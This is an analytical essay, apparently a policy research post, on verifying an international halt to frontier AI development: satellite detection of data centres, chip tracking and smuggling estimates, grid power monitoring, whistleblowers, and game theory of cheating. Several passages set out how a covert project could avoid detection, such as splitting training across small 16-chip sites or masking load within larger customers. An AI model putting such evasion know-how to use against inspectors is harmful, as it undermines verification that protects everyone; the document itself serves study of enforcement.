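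The 10 MW limit rests on a single open-source analysis. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres, and it found every one above 10 MW in the sample but missed all of those below, of which there were only four. As Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, the result shows that searchers can find sites of 10 MW, but not that they would miss smaller ones if they tried harder.

Some sites well above the limit could escape notice too. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. It expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if the owner tries to conceal them, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. For similar reasons, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp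 and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite pictures only as a supplement to stronger methods.

The electricity supply to the largest sites is also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI agreement, note that an aluminium smelter uses about as much power as a large data centre, and that satellites can easily see the transmission lines serving it. They suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that none has been converted into a data centre.

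A site at the 10 MW limit is still powerful. If 10,000 H100s each ran at half of their peak 10¹⁵ operations per second, they would reach the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in less than three days. Satellites can therefore help enforce a limit on the largest projects, but a stricter limit needs other methods of detection.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend focusing on chips rather than buildings. They calculate that a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, which they think a government could hide. When they wrote, about 500 data centres worldwide used more than 10 MW, and over 80% of data-centre power went to uses other than AI. Inspectors who searched buildings would therefore spend most of their time in the wrong ones, some of which hold government secrets.

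Fewer than 20 factories make AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. In the worst case, governments could stop production. A factory for advanced chips would be far too large and complicated to build in secret today.

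New chips are therefore fairly easy to track, but millions are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's ownership data to see how many of those chips outsiders could account for. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

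That million is a rough ceiling on the size of any hidden project. If the missing chips were all H100s in one place, they would need about a gigawatt of power, and the site would be visible in satellite images. To keep every site below 10,000 chips, the owner would need at least a hundred sites, each with its own electricity supply and people who knew about it. Chip records and satellite images are therefore more useful together. Even so, one hidden site of 10,000 chips would account for only 1% of the missing million, so the records are very little help in determining whether such a site exists. Knowing which company owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in.

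Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a limit on compute into three tasks: keeping declared chips within the rules, making sure new chips go to declared sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. They conclude that the search for undeclared chips would fail first as the number of chips needed for a violation dropped. Inspectors doing the other two tasks already know where the chips are, and can shut down a declared site they have doubts about. A lower limit makes their work more expensive, but it can make an undeclared site impossible to distinguish from its neighbours.

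If inspectors track every new chip, the search gets easier over time, because undeclared compute can come only from the stock that existed when the agreement began, and that stock will age. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine whether people could use gaming cards in place of AI chips, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### What smuggling shows

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, where demand for them is high. These restrictions are the best available test of how well governments can control chips when people have strong reasons to evade the controls.

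Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled through 2025 (90% confidence interval). One method started with indictments and news investigations, which together alleged that nearly 300,000 H100e had disappeared or been diverted. The researchers reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. They assumed that reporters and investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of smuggling, most likely about a quarter, partly because investigators catch a similar share of tax evasion and corporate fraud. This produced a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

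In the other method, the researchers multiplied the likely number of dealers selling smuggled chips in China in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. They then added an allowance for buyers who avoided dealers. This gave a median of 700,000. The combined median for the two methods was 660,000 H100e.

The two methods use partly different evidence, so their rough agreement is encouraging, but both rely on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI says the evidence is not enough to tell whether the detection rate is closer to 10% or 80%.

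Even at the median estimate, the leakage is serious. It amounts to about 3% of the world's AI compute, twice the 1.5% that Plan A assumes would stay hidden under its agreement. The 3% may overstate what would stay hidden, because the Chinese government may know where many of the smuggled chips are and would have to declare them if it joined. But an agreement that began tomorrow would start with hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners have already worked to hide how they got them.

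The same evidence shows how much outsiders can trace. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving some 50,000 unexplained.

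C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced much smaller quantities using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. In September, it reported that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on the way to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the total, because it counted only chips that the documents named. Still, its analysts could identify a purchase of a few dozen chips without inspectors, informers or any legal power to demand records.

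Such tracing often comes too late to stop the chips. On 8 December 2026 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese executive working on Megaspeed's behalf had conspired to divert servers to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The new charges extend the Supermicro case, and prosecutors allege that the scheme deceived American inspectors after the chips had already left, as The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports. (Epoch AI had treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases in April, so if the allegations turn out to cover some of the same servers, its total of alleged diversions is too high.)

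Discovering missing chips late is less damaging to an arms-control agreement than to an export ban. An export ban has failed once the chips reach the buyer, but a secret training project still needs months or years of work after that. If inspectors learn that 50,000 chips are missing, they know roughly how large a project to look for, even if they don't know where it is.

Chip smuggling is easier to detect than a secret government project in some ways and harder in others. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can ask them how many they sell, whereas a secret project would not advertise. But nobody has recorded the location of every chip since it left the factory, and the country receiving the smuggled chips has no obligation to help find them. An agreement could change both conditions.

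### What the electricity grid can reveal

Satellites and chip records are least useful against small sites, which matter more if developers can divide one training run among many of them. Researchers have developed ways for each site to train its own copy of a model and only occasionally exchange results with the others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) forecasts that the continued spread of such methods could make large training runs physically undetectable within a decade.

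Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, asks whether electricity records could expose even very small sites. He starts with 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility under the MIRI draft. A server uses about one kilowatt (kW) per chip, so 16 chips need about 16 kW. Cooling adds roughly 60%, for a total of about 26 kW. An average American household uses 1.2 kW, so 16 chips in a private house would continuously use as much electricity as 20 homes, and the electricity company would notice.

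A 26 kW load is unremarkable in a commercial building. Parshall estimates that 943,000 American commercial buildings use more than 25 kW on average. But most businesses use far more electricity during the day than at night, whereas a training site runs around the clock and its use stays steady. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had similarly steady use in a typical month. If even 1% of the 943,000 buildings had such steady use, inspectors would have fewer than 10,000 to visit.

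Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about using electricity consumption to find a site. They point out that cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories also run continuously, and conclude that a 100-chip site has no distinctive power signature. Parshall's measurements suggest that such customers are rare enough to check individually, although they come from a convenience sample that may not represent the whole country.

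A training site might also share a meter with a much larger customer, in which case its use would not stand out. Parshall's answer to this is random inspection. He estimates that about 235,000 places in the United States use enough electricity to mask a 16-chip site. Suppose that a secret training run uses k of them, and that inspectors visit a fraction f of all the candidates within two years. The chance that they miss every hidden site is:

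(1 − f)^k

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 131 such sites to finish in two years. Inspectors would have to visit about 2.3% of the candidates, or roughly 2,650 a year, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The table gives Parshall's results for three sizes of run.

| Size of run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year | If inspectors overlook half the sites they visit |
|---|---|---|---|
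| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |

For comparison, the American workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Under the assumptions least favourable to inspectors, Parshall's figures rise to about 40,000, 6,700 and 800.

The larger the secret run, the easier it is to catch, because it needs more sites and inspectors have to find only one. Using fewer, bigger sites doesn't help the cheater much, because a 10²⁷ FLOP run at a single site would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW, and only about fifty industrial plants in the country use enough power to mask that. Small runs are harder to catch. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, would need only two 16-chip sites. By the same formula, inspectors would then need to make about 91,000 visits a year, three times as many as OSHA makes.

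Electricity companies already search for hidden users of about this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from the provincial utility, BC Hydro. Parshall estimates from police records that the lamps at each site used 20 to 32 kW, which implies 3,000 to 4,800 sites, or fewer if one counts fans and cooling. BC Hydro installed smart meters for its customers and compared the electricity entering each part of the network with the amount the meters recorded, since a gap could indicate theft. It says that smart meters cut theft by more than 80%.

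BC Hydro's experience is an encouraging but imperfect precedent. Theft had been falling since 2012, and the utility began using the network comparison only in late 2014, so that method explains little of the early drop. The figures are also the utility's own, and an opposition critic disputed them. Because the growers were stealing, BC Hydro had a gap between electricity supplied and electricity billed to look for, and a financial reason to look. An AI site that paid its bills would create no such gap. Somebody would have to ask the utility to search for unusual customers, which raises privacy questions. In Sacramento, campaigners have sued over the practice of giving police lists of homes that used a lot of electricity.

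Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the data and that the site takes its power from the grid. Those assumptions are reasonable when the American government is looking for a private group in the United States, but much less so when the suspect is a foreign government, which can control its own utilities. Grid monitoring is therefore most useful to a government that intends to comply and wants to make sure that nobody on its territory is cheating.

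Power meters can also help inspectors at sites they already know about. Training a model repeats the same steps, so a data centre's power draw rises and falls with a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that looks for this rhythm at the meter. It can distinguish training from running a finished model, which would help inspectors check that a site was being used as its owner declared.

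### What people might reveal

Baker and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation RAND, propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle expose a violation by itself. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues designed this system to detect projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and they do not claim it would find a few dozen chips.

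The hardware layers would give inspectors more precise information, but they are not ready. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around them until engineers have done much more research and testing. Governments could start using the human layers soon. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, Meta 529 for Llama 3, and Google 1,254 for Gemini. These lists leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

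A secret project is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. If, for illustration, each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of revealing the project in a given year, a team of 300 has a 95% chance of exposure within the year, and a team of 30 has a 26% chance. But 1% may be far too high for a project that a police state protects. Soviet leaders hid the true size of their biological weapons programme for 17 years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, although the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

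Governments could try to make people more likely to talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) takes as its model the American financial regulator's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher adds that governments could offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows. Members of that treaty have the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any site, and the host may not refuse. No country has used this right, so it is hard to know how well it would work in a dispute between great powers.

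Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent. If the three human layers (whistleblowers, interviews and spies) were independent and each missed half of all violations, only one violation in eight would escape all three. But they are likely to fail together, because a small, loyal, carefully watched team would produce few whistleblowers, be well prepared for interviews, and be hard for spies to recruit from. Baker and colleagues recognise that a violator might use such a team. That risk is a good reason to combine human sources with chip records, which could reveal a missing shipment however loyal the team was.

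AI could also shrink the team by doing the work of engineers, but at least for now, people would still have to install and repair the machines. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip site needs a technician's visit about once a year, so a network of 130 sites would keep at least one or two people busy full time. Electricians and internet providers might also notice something odd.

### Research that needs only a few chips

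The MIRI draft would restrict research as well as chips. Scher examined how governments could check such a restriction and listed 28 possible measures. Eight are meant to find or prevent secret projects, twelve to watch organisations known to have the relevant skills, five to check what declared chips are doing, and three to keep dangerous AI systems and methods from spreading.

Research is much harder to detect than training because experiments can be very small. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less compute than the equivalent of eight H100 chips. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

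On Parshall's figures, eight H100s would use about 13 kW with cooling. An electricity company might notice that load in a house, but probably not in an office block. Eight chips are also well within the MIRI draft's limit for unmonitored clusters, so an inspector who found them would still have to learn whether their owner had used them for a banned experiment. Such an experiment might leave behind only some code and a page of notes.

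Secret researchers would still eventually need to test their ideas at scale, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important advances show their full benefit only at scale. Larger tests would require more chips, which would make the researchers easier to find. They might be tempted to use a declared cluster instead, so Scher puts a high value on reviewing the code of every declared training run for unfamiliar methods. The review would keep new methods off the biggest machines, though it would not catch anyone who had a large enough secret cluster.

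Organisations that admit to having the relevant skills are easier to watch. Inspectors could work inside them permanently, as nuclear regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could read all of a company's code and report only possible violations, keeping its other secrets private. Scher is less impressed by some simpler ideas, such as having several employees sign a statement that no forbidden work is under way, because a competent cheater could easily arrange that.

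Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of finding undeclared projects. A ban would also reduce the number of people to look for. Researchers would risk prison and investors would leave, and Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research might fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. That estimate is speculative and covers all work that would continue, whether openly or in secret. Those who carried on would presumably include the people most determined to hide.

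Scher warns that governments could misuse many of these measures to suppress legitimate research or spy on political opponents. The risk is low for whistleblower programmes but high for software that monitors everything a researcher types.

Searchers can look for a secret project's rare experts as well as its chips, but only until AI systems can do most AI research themselves. After that, the project could run its AI researchers on the same chips as its experiments. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem, especially after that point. Inspectors could more easily justify reading everything an AI system writes than everything a person writes, but they could do so only on chips they had already found.

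## Could a small hidden AI project catch up?

An agreement can hold even if inspectors miss some secret data centres, as long as those are too small to do much harm. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000 H100e, so it matters what a team could do with that much computing power, or with several such sites.

A small hidden team could be dangerous in two ways. It might overtake the open projects and give its government power over all other governments, a risk that depends on how fast it moves compared with those projects. It might also build a system that nobody can control, which would be dangerous even if the team were years behind the leaders.

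### Half a million chips against 200 million

In one branch of *AI 2040*, China signs Plan A but secretly keeps an AI project going. A co-author told a reader that the hidden project has computing power equal to about 500,000 H100 chips. The world has about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research, so the hidden project is outnumbered about 200 to 1.

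The hidden project seems to need about fourteen years, until around 2044, to reach superintelligence, even though the pause begins when superintelligence is only about a year away and the open projects publish their methods. The proposed explanation is that compute is a key driver of progress and the hidden project has very little of it.

One can check this roughly. Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) about five times faster. This means that speed grows with compute raised to the power 0.7, because 10^0.7 is about 5. A team with 200 times less compute than another would be 200^0.7, or about 41, times slower. Working alone, it would need about 41 years to do what the other team does in one, but fourteen years is plausible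 if it can copy much of what the open projects publish.

The exponent is a guess, though, and the result depends heavily on it. It could be close to 1 if experiments are the bottleneck, but much lower if good researchers are, in which case a team short of chips would lose less. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research, and that studies of the question disagree.

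The number of hidden chips is uncertain too. The AI Futures Project estimated that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its median estimate was about 1.5 million H100e, not counting the chance that someone later finds the project. The 500,000 chips in the story are therefore only a third of the median. The following table shows how many years a hidden project would need, without copying, to do the work that the open projects could do in one year if they raced with 100 million chips.

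| Hidden chips (H100e) | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8 years | 126 years | 1,000 years |
| 500,000 | 5 years | 41 years | 200 years |
| 1.5 million | 3.5 years | 19 years | 67 years |
| 2.8 million | 3 years | 12 years | 36 years |

If the exponent is 0.7 or more, the hidden project is far too slow on its own. If it is 0.3, even 100,000 chips would be enough to finish within the decade that Plan A is meant to last.

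Half a million chips is also small only compared with 200 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total supply today at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, out of about 20 million worldwide. Running at half their peak speed, 500,000 H100s would pass the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in a little over an hour. Even if a project of that size never overtook the open ones, it might still build something very dangerous.

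Under Plan A, the gap would widen every year. Forethought estimates that the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 in the scenario, so 500,000 hidden chips would fall from 1/400 of the total to roughly 1/40,000. But the open projects are supposed to stop at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and even a slow project can overtake one that has stopped. Plan A expects inspectors to find the hidden project before then. One of its authors, answering a reader, thought that better lie detectors and ways of auditing AI systems would make the parties very confident by 2040 that there was no hidden project. Even without such advances, a project running from 2030 to 2044 with a 10% chance of discovery each year has only a 23% chance of staying hidden throughout.

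### Using the methods that others ban

Under Plan A, a hidden team might end up with better methods than the open projects. The governments in the agreement would ban the published algorithms they considered too dangerous to use, but Davidson points out that a defector could adopt all of them at once.

A critic in the discussion of the scenario went further, arguing that researchers who are free to publish will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to make superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. This argument is partly conceded in the plan, according to which a new approach to AI would go straight to any hidden projects and could not be taken back.

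Forethought suggests some partial remedies. Companies could keep their work more secure, favour methods that pay off only on very large training runs, and design their software so closely around their own chips that it runs badly on others. Plan A would also steer companies towards kinds of progress that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of practice tasks for training. A new network design is easier to copy because a researcher can describe it in a few pages.

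### What a team can learn from eight chips

These remedies depend on how much progress comes from methods that need a lot of compute. Scher cites two relevant studies from 2025.

Peter Barnett found that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less than eight H100s' worth of compute. That is around 10²¹ FLOP in total, which eight H100s running at half speed could do in about three days. A project with 500,000 chips could run more than 60,000 such experiments at once, so a lack of chips would hardly slow its work on this half of the innovations. A shortage of good ideas, or of people to think of them, would limit it much sooner.

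Barnett's finding weakens the case for policing research by counting chips, but it has limits. Half of the innovations may account for much more or much less than half of the progress. They are also ones that Meta and DeepSeek chose for enormous training runs. They are easy to identify in hindsight because they ended up in leading models, but a small hidden team would have hundreds of promising results from small experiments and would need a lot of computing power to find out which ones work in a large model.

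Gundlach and co-authors found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale at which developers use them. A hidden team's small experiments may therefore lead it to reject a method that would have been valuable on a large run. Even if an open project publishes which methods work at large scale, the hidden team may gain little from them. For example, if a new method saves 90% of the computation on the very largest runs but only 20% on small ones, a team that can do only small runs saves 20%, however well it understands the published paper.

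This is more reassuring about a few enthusiasts with a rack of servers than about a government. A state with 100,000 hidden chips could test many ideas at a scale only the leading companies could manage a few years ago.

### Starting from the best model that exists

A hidden project would start with whatever models its government had when the agreement began, and any it had stolen. One of Plan A's authors said that secret projects are "much more worrying" if the agreement starts after AI systems have taken over the work of programming AI. If it starts a year before that point, as in the scenario, he thought the situation looked very good.

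*Executive summary*, a digest of the scenario, quotes the plan's reason for not letting anyone download the best new models. In the scenario without a slowdown, projects with enormous amounts of compute take only two months to get from AI that outperforms top human experts to superintelligence. A hidden project that is 41 times slower would need almost seven years, and one with 1.5 million chips would need a little over three years. With an exponent of 0.3, a project with 500,000 chips would need about ten months. So on the same assumptions that made a hidden project look hopeless, one stolen copy of an expert-level model could save it decades of work.

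Such models may be close. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes AI as already superhuman at many aspects of software development and says its capabilities there are doubling every seven months. Rodriguez and Cox report that in July 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. His team has since moved its dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab.

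An early agreement is much safer than a late one. Today a hidden team would still need skilled people, who are scarce and might reveal the project. In two years it might need only a copy of a model and enough chips to run it.

It is less clear how much AI researchers would help a team with few chips. The lab in that estimate has plenty, but a hidden team would have to divide a fixed stock between running its AI researchers and running the experiments they propose. If experiments are the bottleneck, a thousand more AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips to test their ideas.

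*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model that favours the sceptics. An AI system's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. Both time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, more compute also leads to better algorithms, so the time horizon grows in proportion to the growth in compute. Taken literally, the model implies that a project whose stock of chips never grew would stop improving, apart from what it copied. But the model assumes that AI can't keep speeding up its own research on fixed hardware, which is what a hidden project would be hoping for. The model is reasonable evidence about the recent past, but it can't settle what happens once AI does most of the research.

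### If everyone else stops

The MIRI agreement would deprive a hidden project of most of this help, because the open projects would stop producing new models and methods. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress builds largely on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. If he is right, a halt would considerably slow a hidden Chinese project.

A small hidden project would have no one to catch up with if all other AI development had stopped. The Plan A author who thought 100,000 hidden chips might be decisive once the chip industry was gone imagined a scenario set in 2040. Talks about restarting AI development are making no progress, while the secret project has made its methods ten to a hundred times more efficient since 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research. Even a hundredfold gain in ten years is only about 58% a year, compared with something like 200% for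 developers today. That pace would leave the project behind in a world full of data centres, but in this scenario it is far ahead of everyone else.

A halt therefore makes a hidden project less likely to build something uncontrollable in a given year, because the project gets less help. But each advance it does make gives it a larger advantage over its rivals. Which effect matters more depends on whether one worries more about losing control of the AI or about what its owner would do with it.

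### How long to keep a training run going

A hidden team with few chips could try to make up for the shortage by training for longer, but this would help only up to a point. A long training run ties the team to the methods and hardware it started with, so if the run would take too long, the team would do better to wait and start later with better ones.

Suppose the team wants the best model it can get by a date D years from now. If chips, methods and budgets together improve at a continuous rate g, a run that starts after s years achieves an amount of useful training proportional to (D − s) × e^(gs). This is greatest when D − s = 1/g. Parshall uses this result, which researchers at Epoch AI published in 2022, in the form

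T = 1/(gH + gS + gI)

where T is the longest run worth starting and the three rates are those of hardware value for money, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For a world under something like the MIRI agreement, Parshall borrows the rates that Robi Rahman used in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), which are yearly growth of 6%, 50% and 3%. The logarithms are 0.058, 0.405 and 0.030, which add up to 0.49, so T is about 740 days. At today's rates they add up to 2.67, and T is about four and a half months.

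| Situation | Hardware per year | Algorithms per year | Spending per year | Longest useful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.37× | 3× | 3.5× | 4.5 months |
| MIRI-style agreement | 1.06× | 1.5× | 1.03× | 2 years |
| Fixed hidden chips, today's algorithms | 1× | 3× | 1× | 11 months |
| Fixed hidden chips, slower algorithms | 1× | 1.5× | 1× | 2.5 years |

The last two rows apply the same formula to a team that can't buy more chips and so has less to gain from waiting.

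Slower progress helps the cheater by allowing longer training runs. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two years. In four and a half months, the same chips would complete only about a fifth of it. But a longer run gives inspectors more time to find the site. If they have a 30% chance of discovering it in any year, the site has an 87% chance of staying hidden through a run of four and a half months, but only a 49% chance through a run of two years.

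The formula leaves out a team's ability to pause a run, switch to a better method and carry on from the model it had. It is still a useful guide to how long inspectors have to find a secret run before it stops being worth finishing.

### Why the chips needed keep falling

A hidden team also benefits from waiting, because as methods improve, a training run that is impossible to hide today may eventually fit in a building that nobody notices.

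Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous system today takes a million H100s. The table shows how long it would take for that number to fall to 100,000, 10,000 and 16. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 would be difficult to hide, 10,000 is near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect, and the MIRI draft would let anyone own 16 without monitoring.

| Yearly gain in algorithms | Down to 100,000 chips | Down to 10,000 | Down to 16 |
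|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (today's rate) | 2 years | 4 years | 10 years |
| 1.5× | 6 years | 11 years | 27 years |
| 1.12× | 21 years | 42 years | 101 years |

At today's rate of progress, limits on chips alone would work for only a few years before a dangerous AI project could be too small for satellites to detect. Scher therefore argues that a durable halt has to cover algorithms and data as well as compute, since progress in one can offset restrictions on another.

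The bottom row shows what research restrictions might achieve if they worked very well. If a ban left 10% of today's research effort, the upper end of Scher's guess, and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 12% a year. Rahman's figure of 50% for a MIRI-style agreement is much less optimistic. Even the 12% could be too low once AI systems do the research, because a ban can scare off human researchers but not copies of a model.

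Nobody knows where the decline would stop. A common rough estimate puts the human brain at 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the same as one H100. Thirty years at that speed comes to about 10²⁴ operations, roughly the MIRI draft's ceiling for a single training run. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, and the thirty-year total leaves out everything that evolution built in before birth. Still, the comparison suggests that algorithms could become far more efficient than today's before reaching any physical limit.

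Plan A's supporters respond to this by setting a deadline. Alexander, at Astral Codex Ten, thinks some modest steps could slow the decline, but that stopping it altogether could take authoritarian-seeming measures or a general slowdown in economic progress. He would rather the parties finish what they need to do within a decade or two. The MIRI drafters would accept tighter control of research in exchange for more time, because they are not confident that anyone can solve alignment by a fixed date.

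## What happens after a cheater is caught?

Outsiders can find a hidden project years before it is finished and still fail to stop it, as they did in Pakistan and North Korea. Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem when most experts were still arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears the consequences will outweigh its gains.

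### When cheating pays

Suppose a government is deciding whether to break an agreement. Success would leave it better off by G than keeping the agreement, and failure would leave it worse off by L. Let p be the chance that others catch the government and stop the project. On average, cheating is then worth:

(1 − p)G − pL

This is positive only when:

p < G/(G + L)

If a cheater would gain as much from going undetected as it would lose from being caught, a 50% chance of getting caught is enough to make cheating pointless. If the gain is ten times the loss, the chance has to be about 91%.

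| Gain compared with loss | Chance of getting caught needed to deter |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as large | 9% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times as large | 91% |
| 100 times as large | 99% |
| No loss at all | 100% |

Since p counts only the projects that others stop, good inspectors are not enough. If they find 90% of secret projects but governments stop only half of those, p is 45%, which is too low to deter a cheater even when the loss is as large as the gain.

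Iklé doubted that governments would make L large. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) describes two military responses that Iklé considered. The injured country could restore the military position it would have had without the agreement. The cheater would then lose only what the agreement had been worth to it, which might be very little. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even." Alternatively, the injured country could punish the cheater with a lasting military build-up. This would deter cheating better, but the injured country would have to pay for it and risk a more intense arms race. Iklé did not expect world opinion to help much, because "memory is so short."

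Roberts adds that many treaty members may not care about a particular violation. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's cheating, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's. A secret superintelligence project might concern more governments because it could threaten everyone, but only if they believed that it could.

### A prize that ends the game

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that no realistic penalty could be large enough to deter cheating. The argument starts from the folk theorem, the game theory result that players who expect to keep meeting can sustain cooperation if they care enough about the future. A cheater gains once, then loses the benefits of cooperation in every later round. For example, suppose cooperation is worth 1 unit a year, and a government values each year 5% less than the one before. Cooperation is then worth 20 units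 in total, so the government would not give it up for a single gain of 15.

Superintelligence could break this logic by ending the game. *Is Covert Development Inevitable Once a Technology Is Known to Be Possible?* calls this an "absorbing" state, one the players can't leave. The winner wouldn't have to be all-powerful, only far enough ahead that its rivals stopped competing, after which nobody could punish it in a later round. The paper describes the prize as "astronomically large, but strictly finite", on the grounds that infinite values lead to absurd conclusions. A finite prize is enough for the argument. If G is a thousand times L, others need a 99.9% chance of catching the cheater to deter cheating.

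The author then applies minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret. A government that pauses might regret it forever, because a rival could cheat and win, whereas a government that cheats risks only sanctions or an attack. In a footnote, the author accepts that this comparison is disputable if the penalty could be nuclear war. Since nobody knows how likely a rival is to cheat, each government assumes the highest probability it can't rule out, and cheats first.

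That step depends heavily on the author's separate claim that nobody can verify a pause. If inspectors could show that a rival was very unlikely to be cheating, the worst value would be much less frightening. The author also expects an agreement to be more permanent than it needs to be. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody wins the race, the game is certain to end eventually, but it has an 82% chance of lasting twenty years.

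### Would winning be worth it?

A reader of the essay made the more basic objection that the cheater might lose too. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the first country to build one gains no advantage and has no reason to hurry. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the same case more forcefully. The website accompanies a book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The page suggests that people who expect a country to defect are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of extinction.

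Let c be the chance that the builder keeps control, G the value of victory to the builder, and D the harm to the builder if it loses control. The expected value of finishing the project is then cG − (1 − c)D. If c is 95%, finishing is attractive as long as D is less than 19 times G, but if c is 5%, G must be more than 19 times D. So two leaders who agree about the military value of superintelligence can reach opposite decisions because their engineers give them different estimates of c.

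A low estimate of c is not enough to stop a leader who is sure that a rival will build superintelligence anyway. If disaster is coming either way, the leader may prefer to take the chance with the country's own engineers. The reply works only if leaders think that control is unlikely and that their rivals either agree or can't finish. The objection requires leaders to believe that the winner would dominate everyone else, that their own side could keep control of the system, and that a secret project could finish before others stopped it.

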